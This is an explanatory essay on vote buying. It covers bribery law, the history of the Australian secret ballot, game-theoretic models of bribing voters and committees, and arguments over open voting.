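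After independence, some states put the ban in their constitutions. Under Pennsylvania's, adopted in 1776, a voter who accepted a reward for his vote lost the right to vote in that election, and the candidate who gave it could not serve for a year. These penalties were light compared with England's 500 pounds. By the 1890s, states were copying the 1883 Act. In 1890 New York required candidates, but not party committees, to report their expenses, so the committees could spend the money instead. Missouri and California went further in 1893 and limited how much candidates could spend.

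Congress made bribery in congressional elections a federal crime in 1870 but repealed that law in 1894. Federal prosecutors later used a general law against defrauding the government to charge men with buying votes in Rhode Island. The Supreme Court rejected this in *United States v. Gradwell* (1917), holding that Congress had left such bribery to the states. Congress made it a federal crime again in 1925.

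Two federal statutes now cover most cases:

| | 52 U.S.C. 10307(c) | 18 U.S.C. 597 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying someone to register | Yes | No |
| Paying someone to vote | Yes | Yes |
| Paying someone not to vote | No | Yes |
| Accepting the payment | Yes | Yes, for voting or not voting |
| Maximum prison term | Five years | One year, or two if the violation was wilful |
| Maximum fine in the statute | 10,000 dollars | Set by general sentencing law |

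The first of these comes from the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It covers an offer of payment even if nobody accepts, according to the text published by GovInfo. It applies whenever a federal office is on the ballot, even if the payer cares only about a local race. In 1996, supporters of rival candidates for local office in Dodge County, Georgia, set up tables at opposite ends of a courthouse hall and bid against each other for absentee votes. Federal prosecutors could charge them because the same ballot included candidates for Congress.

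### Why these cases are hard to prove

Neither the payer nor the voter is likely to report a sale. The losing candidate has a reason to complain, but may have bought votes too. In Penryn and Falmouth, where people claimed in 1900 that "every man in the place was bought", both parties had bribed voters and neither petitioned. Honest losers also had reasons not to petition. The Liberals in Thanet believed that the Conservative Harry Marks had won the seat corruptly in 1906, but Rix reports that they could not easily afford a petition and feared he would tamper with their witnesses.

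Even a witness's admission of receiving money may not prove the crime. A prosecutor has to show that the money was for the vote, and the coins disguised as tobacco in Hindon came without any explanation. Parliament offered immunity in 1729 and 1883 to get people to talk, but a witness who can escape punishment by accusing somebody else has a reason to exaggerate.

In 1910 Judge A. Z. Blair of Adams County, Ohio, let it be known that people who confessed to selling their votes would receive light sentences. Almost 1,700 did, about a quarter of the county's voters, and they lost the right to vote for five years. Few other American courts have come close to that number, but it suggests how much bribery can go unreported.

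The same silence makes it hard to know how common vote buying was. The University of Virginia's *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* describes a long dispute among historians of the United States. Philip Converse thought it most likely that around 40 percent of the vote in some crowded city districts was fraudulent, while Walter Dean Burnham considered traceable corruption marginal. Richard Bensel's study of drunkenness and bribery at the polls relies on 48 disputed congressional elections, which were unlikely to be typical. Losing candidates and reformers had reasons to allege fraud, and participants had reasons to deny it, so neither side's claims are strong evidence.

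### Where the offence begins and ends

The oldest hard case is giving a voter a drink. Under English law, this is treating only if the giver has a corrupt purpose, and UK Parliament's *19th century elections* notes that ordinary hospitality does not count. Because judges could disagree about purpose, Wheelhouse advised candidates to give no refreshments to anyone connected with the election. In 1892 two Conservative MPs lost their seats because they had helped pay for entertainments held by local party groups. Three years later the MP for Lancaster kept his seat, despite a programme of dances and potato pie suppers, because he had not paid for any of it. Judges could apply this test fairly easily, but a candidate could pass it by letting richer friends pay.

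Giving voters a ride to the polls is legal in the United States, but the 1883 Act banned paying for one. Candidates had spent 273,000 pounds on transport in 1880, and some had long disguised bribes as travel money by giving voters more than the journey cost. MPs objected that the ban would keep old and sick people, and those in remote parts of Scotland, from voting. The American rule avoids that problem, though cash for the fare is easier to abuse than a free ride.

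Paying people to vote is a federal crime when a federal office is on the ballot, even if the payer doesn't ask whom they support. Starbucks offered free coffee to people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election, then extended the offer to everyone after lawyers pointed out the legal problem. Some states allow such payments in purely local elections, and Hasen's 2000 article gives California as an example. In 2015, a voter group in Los Angeles held a $25,000 lottery open to everyone who voted in a school board race. In 2006, Arizona voters rejected a plan to give $1 million to one randomly chosen voter at each general election.

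A turnout lottery open to everyone largely avoids the usual objections to vote buying, that the sellers would be poor and the buyers would enrich themselves. Hasen also considers the objection that a vote belongs partly to the community and so is not the voter's to sell. Such a lottery may make elections more equal, since poorer people vote less often and a small prize means more to them. But a private payer can limit the offer to neighbourhoods that favour one candidate, which makes paying people to turn out much like paying them to vote for that candidate.

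*Brown v. Hartlage* protected a candidate's promise to take a lower salary, which Justice Brennan compared to a promise of lower taxes. Brown had withdrawn the pledge within days, after learning that it might break Kentucky law, but a state court still voided his election. Kentucky argued that salary pledges favoured rich candidates who could afford to work for less. Brennan replied that the state could not protect poorer candidates by keeping voters from hearing the offer. The decision leaves candidates free to promise a particular group a great deal of public money, provided they do it openly and through the government.

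Vote swaps are bargains over individual votes that involve no money. In 2000, two websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely divided states with supporters of Al Gore in safe states, so that each would vote for the other's candidate. Neither partner could check how the other had voted. Both sites closed after California's secretary of state threatened one of them with prosecution. A federal appeals court ruled in *Porter v. Bowen* (2007) that the Constitution protected the swaps, because the participants were expressing political views and nobody was making a private profit.

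### Elon Musk's payments to petition signers

In October 2024 America PAC, which Elon Musk had founded to support Donald Trump, asked people to sign a petition for free speech and the right to bear arms. Only registered voters in seven closely contested states could take part. The group paid people 47 dollars for each voter they persuaded to sign, and raised this to 100 dollars in Pennsylvania. Musk also promised to give a million dollars to a signer each day until the election.

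Prosecutors did not need to find a witness, because Musk had advertised the payments. The dispute was over what he was paying for. Hasen called the million-dollar prizes clearly illegal, arguing that a prize open only to registered voters pays people to register. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, thought this less clear, because Musk was paying for signatures and most signers were presumably already registered. The timing supports Hasen's reading, because Musk announced the prizes two days before Pennsylvania's registration deadline, which gave unregistered people there a new reason to register at once.

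The Justice Department warned the group that the prizes might break federal law, but did not bring charges before the election. Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued to stop the prizes as an illegal lottery. At a hearing the day before the election, the group's representatives said it had selected the winners to act as its spokespeople, not picked them by chance. Judge Angelo Foglietta allowed the payments to continue. That defence led an Arizona woman to sue, saying she had given the group her personal details for a chance to win that did not exist. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss her case.

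Musk repeated the method in Wisconsin in 2025, before an election for the state's supreme court. America PAC offered voters 100 dollars to sign a petition against "activist judges". Musk then posted that he would give a million dollars each to two people who had already voted. Wisconsin forbids offering anyone something worth more than a dollar to vote. Musk soon deleted the post and said the money would go to spokespeople for the petition. The state's attorney general, Josh Kaul, asked the courts to stop him, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Musk handed over the cheques at a rally. The candidate he supported lost by about ten percentage points.

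Neither the Philadelphia ruling nor the refusal in Wisconsin settled whether the payments were vote buying. In June 2025 the Wisconsin Democracy Campaign, a watchdog group, sued Musk and America PAC to have a court decide the question.

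## The Australian ballot and how it spread

Voters in France, Belgium, Switzerland and many American states used paper ballots in the first half of the nineteenth century, but a vote buyer could usually still tell how each person had voted. In 1856 the Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced a ballot that prevented this. *The secret ballot with an antipodean twist* (Brent, 2019) estimates that roughly 60 percent of countries now use a version of it.

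### Party tickets

Under the older systems, voters brought their own ballot papers. They could write one at home, cut one out of a newspaper or take one from a candidate's agent on the way in. In France, Brent writes, agents waited outside the polling place, thrust a paper into the voter's hand and sometimes followed him to the box to make sure he put that paper in.

An observer could work out almost every American voter's choice from the colour of his party ticket, according to the University of Virginia's *How the Other Half (plus) Voted*. Party watchers wrote these choices down and used the lists at the next election. Some election officials secretly marked a code beside each voter's name to show which ticket he had handed in, so a vote buyer with access to the list could check the vote without being at the poll.

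A careful voter could fold his ticket and hide it, but a man who had sold his vote wanted the payer to see it.

Several states tried to fix this while still letting the parties print the tickets. Some required white paper, and parties responded by printing on cream (Design Observer, 2018). California banned colours and designs, and by 1876 it required every ticket to be on paper of the same size and kind and voters to fold their tickets four times. But parties still handed out the tickets, and a voter could show his to anyone.

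An 1851 Massachusetts law required voters to put their tickets in official envelopes, according to *The Australian Ballot System as Embodied in the Legislation of Various Countries*, an 1889 handbook that the Boston lawyer John Wigmore wrote to promote the reform. Bystanders could still see which ticket a voter put in. In 1853 a new majority made the envelope optional, and from then on asking for one showed that a voter wanted to hide his choice.

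### The four parts of the Australian ballot

Each part of the Australian ballot removes a different way of checking a vote:

- The state prints the papers, and they all look alike. A payer can no longer recognise a vote by its colour or size.
- Every paper lists all the candidates, so the paper in a voter's hand does not reveal which side he is on.
- Officials issue the papers only at the polling place, one to each voter. A payer cannot supply a marked paper and watch it go into the box.
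- The voter marks the paper alone in a compartment and folds it before coming out, so nobody sees where he puts the mark.

States that printed a separate ballot for each party needed another safeguard against vote buying. New York and New Jersey passed laws in 1890 that provided separate official party ballots but also let voters use ballots they had obtained outside the booths, according to Chest of Books' *Ballot Part 3*. An agent could therefore still hand a voter his ballot. *Present Status of Ballot Laws in the United States* describes a safeguard in Missouri, which also printed a separate ballot for each party. Officials gave each voter one ballot from every party. He took them all into the booth, marked one, and handed back the whole set folded, and the unused ballots went into a separate box. If he had been allowed to keep the unused ballots, he could have shown the payer which one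 was missing.

The third part fails if a single blank paper leaves the polling place. In a trick called the Tasmanian dodge, the first voter puts a forged paper in the box and brings his genuine one out blank. The payer's agent marks it and gives it to a second voter, who puts it in the box and brings out his own blank paper, and so on. The agent knows how each of these later voters voted because he marked their papers. Wigmore knew of only one attempt in Australia, in 1868, which officials caught immediately. Quebec guarded against the dodge with a numbered slip attached to each paper. When the voter returned from the booth, the official compared the slip's number with the voter's, then tore off the slip and destroyed it before the vote went into the box.

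A voter willing to sell his vote could also make his ballot recognisable with an unusual mark, or hold it up for others to see. Britain and Canada therefore threw out any ballot with a mark that could identify the voter. Wigmore complained that some officials and courts, especially in Scotland and Canada, were too suspicious in applying this rule. Massachusetts fined voters $5 to $100 for deliberately letting someone see how they were voting.

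### Victoria and South Australia

The first parliamentary elections in Australia, held in New South Wales in 1843, took place mostly in pubs. Voters wrote their candidate's name on a piece of paper and signed it, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *What is the secret ballot*. Elections could be violent. In 1855 a riot at the poll in West Adelaide injured a constable and several civilians, and mounted police had to clear the crowd, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Papers on Parliament No. 37*.

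Francis Dutton first proposed a secret ballot in South Australia's legislature in 1851, but nothing came of it for several years. In Victoria, the government opposed a similar proposal by William Nicholson and soon fell. Victoria's law received assent on 19 March 1856 and South Australia's on 2 April, according to Documenting Democracy's *Electoral Act 1856 (Vic)*.

Victorians voted by crossing out the names of the candidates they did not want, and officials numbered the papers. South Australia left the numbers off so that nobody could link a paper to a name on the electoral roll. By 1858 its voters were marking a cross in a square beside the candidate they wanted, as most voters do now.

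Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the Australian ballot. The Centre of Democracy's *South Australia introduced the secret ballot* names William Boothby, an electoral official. Wigmore names Dutton, but relied heavily on Dutton's own account. Brent points out that a French lawyer, Jacques-Vincent Delacroix, had proposed a very similar system for referendums during the French Revolution. Each voter would mark a printed paper unseen in a compartment, fold it and put it in a closed box. It is not known whether anyone in Australia had heard of this proposal.

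In Victoria the ballot's opponents were mainly conservatives. In South Australia Robert Torrens, a member of the government, argued strenuously against the ballot, but he later told a British parliamentary inquiry that experience had changed his mind. Dutton told the inquiry that even the idea of coercing voters had died out in the colony. He was praising his own law, so Torrens's evidence probably deserves more weight.

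Tasmania and New South Wales adopted the system in 1858. New Zealand passed a law that year which kept bystanders out of the polling place but still made voters tell a clerk whom they supported. It adopted the Australian ballot in 1870.

### The Ballot Act 1872

Before 1872, British voters' choices could stay on record after election day. *The Secret Ballot* (Hutchison, 2022) reproduces a printed list from Bury St Edmunds showing that George Abel of Northgate Street voted only for Edward Greene in 1868. Abel's landlord, customers and neighbours could all look up his vote.

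Radicals had wanted a secret ballot since the 1820s, mainly to free tenants from landlords who threatened to evict them if they voted the wrong way. In 1839, 216 MPs supported a motion for it, according to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*. The Chartists, a mass movement for political reform, included it among their six demands. But one of their leaders, Feargus O'Connor, thought secrecy "put a mask on an honest face" and got it removed from their 1848 petition.

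Opponents of the secret ballot, including the philosopher John Stuart Mill, argued that voters acted on behalf of everyone who had no vote, so the public was entitled to see how they voted. Landowners also had a more selfish reason to keep voting public, because it helped them preserve what they called their "legitimate influence" over tenants.

Few people outside Parliament were demanding the change by then. William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, had once called the ballot "trash" (PoliticsHome, 2022). He agreed to it partly to bring the Radical John Bright into his government. The 1868 general election had also been notably corrupt, and the inquiry that heard Dutton and Torrens recommended a secret ballot in 1870. The House of Lords rejected the first bill in 1871.

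When the bill returned in 1872, the Lords voted by 83 to 67 to make secrecy optional, which The Spectator said would turn it into a sham. The Duke of Richmond, who proposed the change, argued that people who were proud of voting openly should be free to continue. Lord Ripon, who was in charge of the bill in the Lords, replied that a briber would demand an open vote as his security (Hansard, 8 July 1872). Another peer had argued that optional secrecy would be worse than open voting, because a man could prove his vote to the person who had bought it and hide it from everyone else, whereas under open voting his neighbours might notice that he had changed sides.

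Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader, found a real weakness in the bill, which let officials mark illiterate voters' papers in front of the candidates' agents. According to Hansard, he estimated from marriage registers that one voter in five was illiterate, and he pointed out that these voters were the most exposed to bribes and threats. His solution was to let everyone vote openly, which would have extended the problem to all voters. A vote seller could pretend to be illiterate so that the buyer's agent would hear his vote, and Wigmore wrote that experience in England had shown this danger.

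The Commons rejected optional secrecy, and on 8 July the Lords dropped it by 157 votes to 138. Some Conservatives voted with the government, including the Duke of Northumberland, who thought that mobs would force people to vote openly if secrecy were optional. The Ballot Act became law ten days later. The Lords had set it to expire in 1880, and Parliament renewed it year by year after that.

The first election under the act was at Pontefract in Yorkshire on 15 August 1872. Hugh Childers, the town's Liberal MP, had to stand again because he had joined the government. He knew the system from his time in Victoria's assembly. Election agents came from all over the country to watch. Rix reports in *‘Watched with considerable curiosity’* that the boards between the compartments at one polling station fitted so badly that voters could see each other. Of the 1,236 people who voted, 199 could not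 read, and officials had to clear the room each time one of them voted. Childers won, nobody alleged bribery, and experienced observers said they had never seen so little drinking at a contested election. But the visiting agents thought bribery would still be perfectly possible, and the general election of 1880 proved them right.

### Ballot papers that a court can trace

British ballots are not completely secret, because a court can find out how someone voted. Under the 1872 act, each ballot paper had a number on the back that also appeared on its counterfoil, the stub left when an official tore the paper off. The official wrote the voter's number from the electoral register on the counterfoil, so anyone with both the counterfoil and the paper could match the vote to the voter.

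The Lords added the numbers, by 162 votes to 91, to deal with people who voted under someone else's name. Lord Cairns argued that every large constituency had dead and absent voters on its register, and that without numbers a false vote would stay in the count even after it was discovered. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Hatherley, replied that a dozen or so bad votes were better than tens of thousands of frightened voters (Hansard, 17 June 1872). Tracing could also identify bought votes, but he said courts did not need it for that, because they could assume that a bribed voter had voted for the briber and subtract one vote from the briber's total.

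The Commons accepted the numbers but insisted on safeguards. Officials and agents had to promise secrecy, and nobody was allowed to see the numbers during the count. A voter could read the number on his own paper and tell it to whoever was buying his vote. Without the second rule, the buyer's agent could then have looked for that number as the papers came out of the box.

Officials sealed the counterfoils in packets when the poll closed, and the ballot papers after the count. The home secretary explained in Hansard (1951) that only a court or the House of Commons could order the packets opened, and that officials destroyed them after a year, or six months for local elections. Someone who had paid for a vote was unlikely to get such an order to check how it was cast. To stop vote buying, it is therefore enough that the voter and the payer cannot get the proof, even if it exists.

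Numbering ballots is harder to defend if voters distrust the people who keep the packets. A vote buyer or employer can also point to the number and claim that he can find out how someone voted. Wigmore doubted that the benefit was worth the trouble, since witnesses told a British inquiry in 1876 that the numbers were of little use.

Ireland kept the British system after independence, although its constitution requires a secret ballot. In *McMahon v Attorney General*, its Supreme Court held that writing the voter's number on the counterfoil broke this rule. A 1972 law ended the practice, according to the Oireachtas debate on the *Electoral (Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1972). Ballot papers kept their serial numbers, but officials no longer recorded who had received which one.

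### The American states

By 1884 Canada, Belgium, Luxembourg and Italy had also adopted versions of the Australian ballot. American reformers were slower. A bill in Michigan in 1885 met with ridicule and lost by 44 votes to 23.

Kentucky passed the first American Australian-ballot law in February 1888. It applied only to city elections in Louisville, because the state constitution required voting by voice in state elections. After the first vote under the law that December, a correspondent told *The Nation* that it was the first city election he had known "which was not bought outright". Massachusetts passed a statewide law in May 1888, which other states used as a model. Wigmore writes that bribery was less of a problem in Massachusetts than elsewhere, and that the law's main aims were to let people vote more freely and to help independent candidates.

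Independents needed help because the parties supplied the tickets. Printing and distributing them took money and a large organisation, so few people could win office without a party's approval. Parties charged their candidates for this work, sometimes a year's salary or more, and these payments were a convenient cover for bribes. Under the Massachusetts law, anyone with signatures from 1,000 voters could get on the ballot for a statewide office, and the state paid for the printing.

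Labour organisations generally supported the reform, as did the followers of the economist Henry George, who had written in favour of it in 1883. Neither major party supported it everywhere. Wigmore recorded how legislators voted in 1889:

| State | Republicans for | Republicans against | Democrats for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 91 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Indiana | 20 | 33 | 79 | 1 |
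| Tennessee | 0 | 17 | 76 | 5 |
| Maine (lower house only) | 16 | 104 | 19 | 0 |

Party advantage seems to explain much of this. Indiana's Democrats took up the reform after losing the very corrupt election of 1888, though Wigmore did not think they were innocent of corruption either. He blamed the dominant Republican party's organisation for the reform's defeat in Maine. New York's Democratic governor, David Hill, vetoed the bill in 1888 and 1889.

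Tennessee's Democrats also wanted the Australian ballot because it would make voting harder for many Black Republicans. With party tickets, a man who could not read could vote by picking the right colour, but with the Australian ballot he had to find a name on a list. Tennessee's law gave such voters no help and applied only in the more populous counties. Many Black Tennesseans had grown up in slavery without schooling, and most who voted were Republicans. Wigmore's list of reasons for the law included the claim that uneducated Black people's votes were easy to buy. The ballot that stopped vote buyers from checking votes could therefore also keep poor people who could not read from voting.

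A state could keep the ballot secret and still accommodate these voters by having two officials from different parties help mark the paper. Wigmore recommended this so that neither official could cheat the voter, or tell a vote buyer how the person voted, without the other official knowing. Kentucky's law also refused help to people who could not read, but a state court struck down that part. Massachusetts helped them only if they had been voters before May 1857. Wigmore believed that people who could not read should not vote, but he wanted states to exclude them openly instead of using the ballot to do it.

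Seventeen more states adopted the system in 1891. Many grouped the candidates by party on the ballot, and some let people vote for a whole party with a single mark, which kept some of the convenience of the old tickets without revealing the vote. Delaware and South Carolina still used party ballots in 1940, according to Family Tree Magazine's *History Matters*. South Carolina was the last state to adopt the Australian ballot, in 1950.

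## Why a vote that cannot be proved is hard to sell

The Australian ballot works against vote buying mainly because voters cannot prove how they voted. Without proof, a buyer cannot easily enforce a paid voter's promise, and threatening a voter is mostly pointless. But secrecy also frees voters from having to justify their choices, and some philosophers think this drawback outweighs the benefit.

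### Secrecy that a voter can waive

*Erosion of the Secret Ballot*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, calls ballot secrecy weak if voters can waive it and strong if it is mandatory. Under either kind, voters can tell anyone how they voted. But a vote buyer has no reason to believe them without proof, since a voter who took the money and voted the other way would say the same thing.

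Laws often ignore this difference. Human-rights declarations require a secret ballot without explaining what that means, according to Elklit's *Why Ballot Secrecy Still Matters*. A standard in a collection kept by the Carter Center, an election observer, is more specific. Under it, voters have a duty to respect secrecy as well as a right to it, and officials must disqualify any ballot whose contents have become known.

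Benlog's *The Secret Ballot is not Optional* (2006) criticises VoiceVote, a proposal to give each voter a paper copy of the ballot with a digital signature showing that it was genuine. The proposal claimed that this did not violate secrecy, because only the voter could decide whether to show the copy. But a voter could use the signed copy to prove to a vote buyer how they had voted. Designers of electronic voting systems call a system receipt-free if it gives voters no such proof.

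Optional proof also exposes people who want to keep their votes secret. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants, 60 of whom voted for his candidate, and each has a receipt proving how they voted. If nobody shows a receipt, each tenant has a 40 percent chance of being an opponent. Then 50 of the loyal tenants show theirs to stay on good terms with him. Of the remaining 50, 40 are opponents, so the chance rises to 80 percent. The last ten loyal tenants now have a strong reason to show their receipts too. Once they do, the landlord knows how everyone voted without having asked to see a receipt.

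Ferejohn (2010), in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, finds the same difficulty in Cicero's plan to let leading citizens see the ballots. He suspects that voters would have tried to please the nobles without being ordered to, though he admits this still needs proving.

### Schelling on the power to be intimidated

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can gain by giving up a choice. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth 20,000 dollars. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than 16,000, and he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for 17,000 would then cost him 22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can accept 16,000 or lose the sale.

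In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling applies similar reasoning to elections. A voter who cannot prove a vote loses something to sell, but is also "stripped of his power to be intimidated". If voters could prove how they voted, there might be no limit to the violence someone could threaten them with, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Without proof, a gang that beats people up after an election cannot pick out the ones who disobeyed, so voters gain no protection by obeying.

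Schelling's house buyer can limit his own options, but voters need the law to deny all of them a receipt showing how they voted, because anyone who gave up the receipt alone would look suspicious.

Voters and payers also have to know that the ballot is secret. Princeton CITP warns that secrecy loses its value if everybody "knows" that the party boss can find out who voted the wrong way, even if he can't. The people making the threats can be mistaken too. Schelling observes that someone who doesn't realise his threat failed to reach its target may still feel obliged to carry it out. An employer who wrongly believes he can identify disloyal workers could likewise punish the wrong people.

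### When a paid voter keeps the bargain

The earlier example can show how much verification a payer needs. The voter prefers candidate A and would lose satisfaction worth c = 5 dollars by voting for B, and B's supporter offers b = 20 dollars for the vote. The supporter promises to pay after the election unless they catch the voter breaking the deal. If the voter does break it, the supporter catches them with probability p.

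A voter who keeps the deal gets b − c, or 15 dollars. One who breaks it votes for A, loses nothing by it, and gets the money unless caught, which is worth (1 − p)b on average. Keeping the deal is at least as good if

b − c ≥ (1 − p)b, or more simply, pb ≥ c.

With b at 20 dollars and c at 5, p must be at least 0.25 for the voter to have no reason to break the deal. If the payer catches only one cheat in ten, breaking the deal is worth 18 dollars on average and keeping it is worth 15, so the voter votes for A. If the payer catches half of them, breaking it is worth only 10, so the voter keeps it.

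A payer with more money needs less verification. At 100 dollars a vote, a one-in-twenty chance of catching a cheat is enough, so a ballot that leaks a little information may still fail to stop a rich payer. The size of the bribe stops mattering only when the chance of catching a cheat is zero.

Suppose the payer relies on gossip and wrongly refuses to pay a fraction r of the voters who kept the deal. Voters who keep the deal now get (1 − r)b − c on average, and the condition becomes (p − r)b ≥ c. If gossip exposes 40 percent of the cheats but also condemns 20 percent of the honest sellers, keeping the deal raises a voter's expected payment by 4 dollars, which is less than the 5 dollars it costs to vote for B. Under a fully secret ballot, the payer is as likely to accuse an honest seller as a cheat, so p − r is zero and no payment is large enough. The same formula covers threats, with b as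 the loss that the employer or gang can inflict, and it gives Schelling's conclusion that a punishment unrelated to the vote cannot influence it.

A voter paid in advance keeps the 20 dollars either way, so the only remaining incentive to vote for B is the punishment the payer can impose on a cheat afterward. If that punishment costs the voter f, the voter keeps the deal when pf ≥ c. The bribe is no longer part of this condition, so offering more makes people keener to take the money but gives them no further reason to vote for B. If the payer can punish cheats only by leaving them out at the next election, and the voter values that future payment at 10 dollars, the payer has to catch half of them. Milo paid each Roman voter 1,000 asses with almost no chance of catching cheats, so he had to hope for gratitude.

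Gratitude affects c. A voter who would feel ashamed of cheating a cousin may lose nothing by voting for B, and so will vote for B even if p is zero. When a voter is paid to stay home, p is close to one because anyone can watch the polling place. The economists John Morgan and Felix Várdy have built a model of vote buying around that fact.

### Buying a committee of three

The compliance condition treats each voter separately. In a small committee, what happens to each member also depends on how the others vote, and *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows that a payer can use this dependence to win without spending anything.

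In his example, three neighbours own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, which needs two of the three votes. Suppose each neighbour would lose 100 if the project passed. They vote openly, and the developer promises each 101 for a yes that changes the result (a pivotal vote) and nothing otherwise. With three voters, a yes is pivotal when exactly one other person votes yes.

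Each neighbour then faces these outcomes:

| How the other two vote | If the neighbour votes no | If the neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 1 (a payment of 101 less the loss of 100) |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 |

Voting yes is never worse and is sometimes slightly better, so all three neighbours vote yes and the project passes. Any one of them could have voted no without changing the result, so no vote was pivotal. The developer therefore owes nothing, and each neighbour has lost 100.

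Meeting beforehand and promising each other to vote no does not help the neighbours. The developer can also offer a dollar for each yes vote that is not pivotal. Voting yes is then the better choice in every row of the table, so the whole committee votes yes and she pays 3 dollars in total. The method also works on larger committees, under any voting rule except unanimity. If the project needed every vote, each yes would be pivotal, and she would have to pay every member the amount she promised for a pivotal vote.

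The neighbours have to believe the developer will pay. If exactly two of them voted yes, she would owe 202, and if she stood to gain only 150, she would be tempted not to pay. Dal Bó assumes that payers keep their word because they deal with many committees and need a reputation for it. He also considers voters who know all the offers and disbelieve any that add up to more than the payer's gain. In that case, a developer with 250 at stake can still win for almost nothing, but one with 150 at stake can no longer count on it. Unlike an ordinary buyer, a payer can therefore benefit from seeming richer than she is.

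If the neighbours vote in secret and the developer learns only whether the project passed, she can no longer tell whose vote was pivotal. She therefore has to make an outcome-contingent payment, a reward that depends on the collective result. The cheapest way to be sure of winning is to promise two neighbours 101 each if the project passes, and the third nothing. The two are then 1 better off if it passes, so they vote yes, and she pays 202.

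At a price of 202, a developer who would gain 150 gives up, but one who would gain 250 pays and keeps 48. The neighbours lose 300 between them, which is more than she gains, so the project does more harm than good. A single landowner who stood to lose the whole 300 would refuse any lower offer, and the developer would go away. With the committee, she needs to compensate only two of the three people she harms. Secrecy stops payers who would gain less than 200 but lets through those who would gain between 200 and 300.

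Dal Bó also finds that secrecy gives no protection against a payer who makes simpler offers. If the developer pays a fixed sum for each yes vote under open voting, she must again compensate two neighbours, at a cost of 200. She does not need to verify votes in a group this small, because a neighbour who gets 101 if the project passes wants it to pass, and one vote in three has a good chance of deciding that. But in a large electorate, if a voter has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the election, a promise of 101 dollars for the result the payer wants is worth about a cent, which will not persuade someone who would pay 5 dollars to vote the other way.

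A committee can protect itself by requiring unanimity. Dal Bó imagines a secret vote, held before the main one, on whether to do so. If one member's vote is enough to adopt the rule, the developer must compensate all three neighbours. That costs at least 300, so she will buy the committee only if she gains more than they lose. If adopting the rule itself needs unanimous support, she can block it by paying one neighbour about 100, and then win the main vote. Requiring unanimity also has a drawback, because it gives every member a veto over everything the committee does.

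### Members who answer to someone else

Unlike the neighbours, who represent only themselves, legislators can lose their seats over a vote. Dal Bó therefore adds a penalty, written η, for a member whose constituents hold them responsible for a bad decision.

Under open voting, this cost falls on each member who votes yes. The payer can compensate two members in full, for 2(100 + η). Or she can use pivotal offers to avoid paying for the project's harm, and pay all three members a total of 3η for the damage to their careers. She chooses whichever is cheaper.

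Under secret voting, constituents see that a bad project passed but not who supported it. Dal Bó assumes that they replace every member, so each member loses 100 + η if the project passes, and the payer must compensate two of them. The table leaves out the extra dollar that tips each member's decision. Its last column shows the result if constituents instead replace nobody because they don't know whom to blame.

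| Cost of being held responsible (η) | Price under open voting | Price under secrecy if all members lose their seats | Price under secrecy if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 150 | 300 | 200 |
| 200 | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| 300 | 800 | 800 | 200 |

Under Dal Bó's assumption, a committee never costs more to buy with open voting than with secret voting, and it costs the same when η is 200 or more. His argument for open voting in legislatures depends on later elections, when constituents can remove the members who voted for the bad project and keep the others. After several elections, the legislature should consist mostly of honest people. Under secrecy, constituents throw out honest members along with corrupt ones, and the replacements are no better on average than the original members.

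The case for open voting is stronger in the last column. Each constituency can replace only its own member, and it may not want to do so over a vote that the member might have opposed. If so, open voting makes bribery more expensive once η exceeds about 67. An ordinary voter in a general election is accountable to nobody and so belongs in the top row, where secrecy raises the price from zero to 200.

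Open voting protects a legislature from bribery only if constituents can tell a good vote from a bad one. If they punish members for opposing bad projects, open voting makes bribery cheaper. Dal Bó also points out that a government can promise a member's district a new road instead of promising the member money. Constituents then have no wish to punish the member for voting yes, so the government can again use pivotal offers.

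Legislatures almost always take their final votes openly. But Ferejohn notes that they allow more secrecy in the committees and party meetings that draft bills and decide which ones reach a vote. Constituents who read the voting record may therefore miss some of the decisions a payer would most like to influence.

### The case for open voting

Legislators vote in public because they use power on behalf of other people. Mill, like other opponents of the British secret ballot, thought that ordinary voters also use power on behalf of others. Brennan and Pettit used this idea to argue against the secret ballot in modern elections in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), and Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys renewed the case against it in *Against the Secret Ballot* (2013).

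One view of voting is that people should vote for whatever they want, and that counting the votes produces a fair compromise between their interests. The other, which Brennan and Pettit trace to Rousseau and Mill, is that people should vote for what they judge best for everyone. Mill wrote that a voter's own wishes should count for no more than they would in "the verdict of a juryman".

Someone can accept this duty and still want a secret ballot. *Secret Ballots* (2006), a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, asks whether voters could complain about public ballots if nobody could buy votes or take revenge for them. It argues that they could not, because voting is an attempt to exert coercive power over other people, which is a reason for those people to know about it. But the post concludes that the practical reasons for secrecy are much stronger. Mill's comparison with a jury also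 supports secrecy to some extent, because jurors have to defend their opinions to each other but deliberate behind closed doors, where the defendant's friends cannot watch them.

Brennan and Pettit next claim that secret voting does not reliably produce good votes on either view. One vote almost never decides a large election, so a voter in a booth loses nothing by voting carelessly or out of spite. They accept that many people vote for the public good anyway, but they assume that people are mostly self-interested and want approval as well as money. If votes were public, voters would have to be able to defend them in conversation, and it is hard to defend a vote by saying it will make you richer.

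In Ferejohn's persuasive example, a university department discusses a job candidate, and everybody seems to agree that she is a leader in her field. Then the members vote in secret and she gets only a few votes. Nobody has to explain why, so nobody can answer the objections, and the department cannot tell her why she was rejected.

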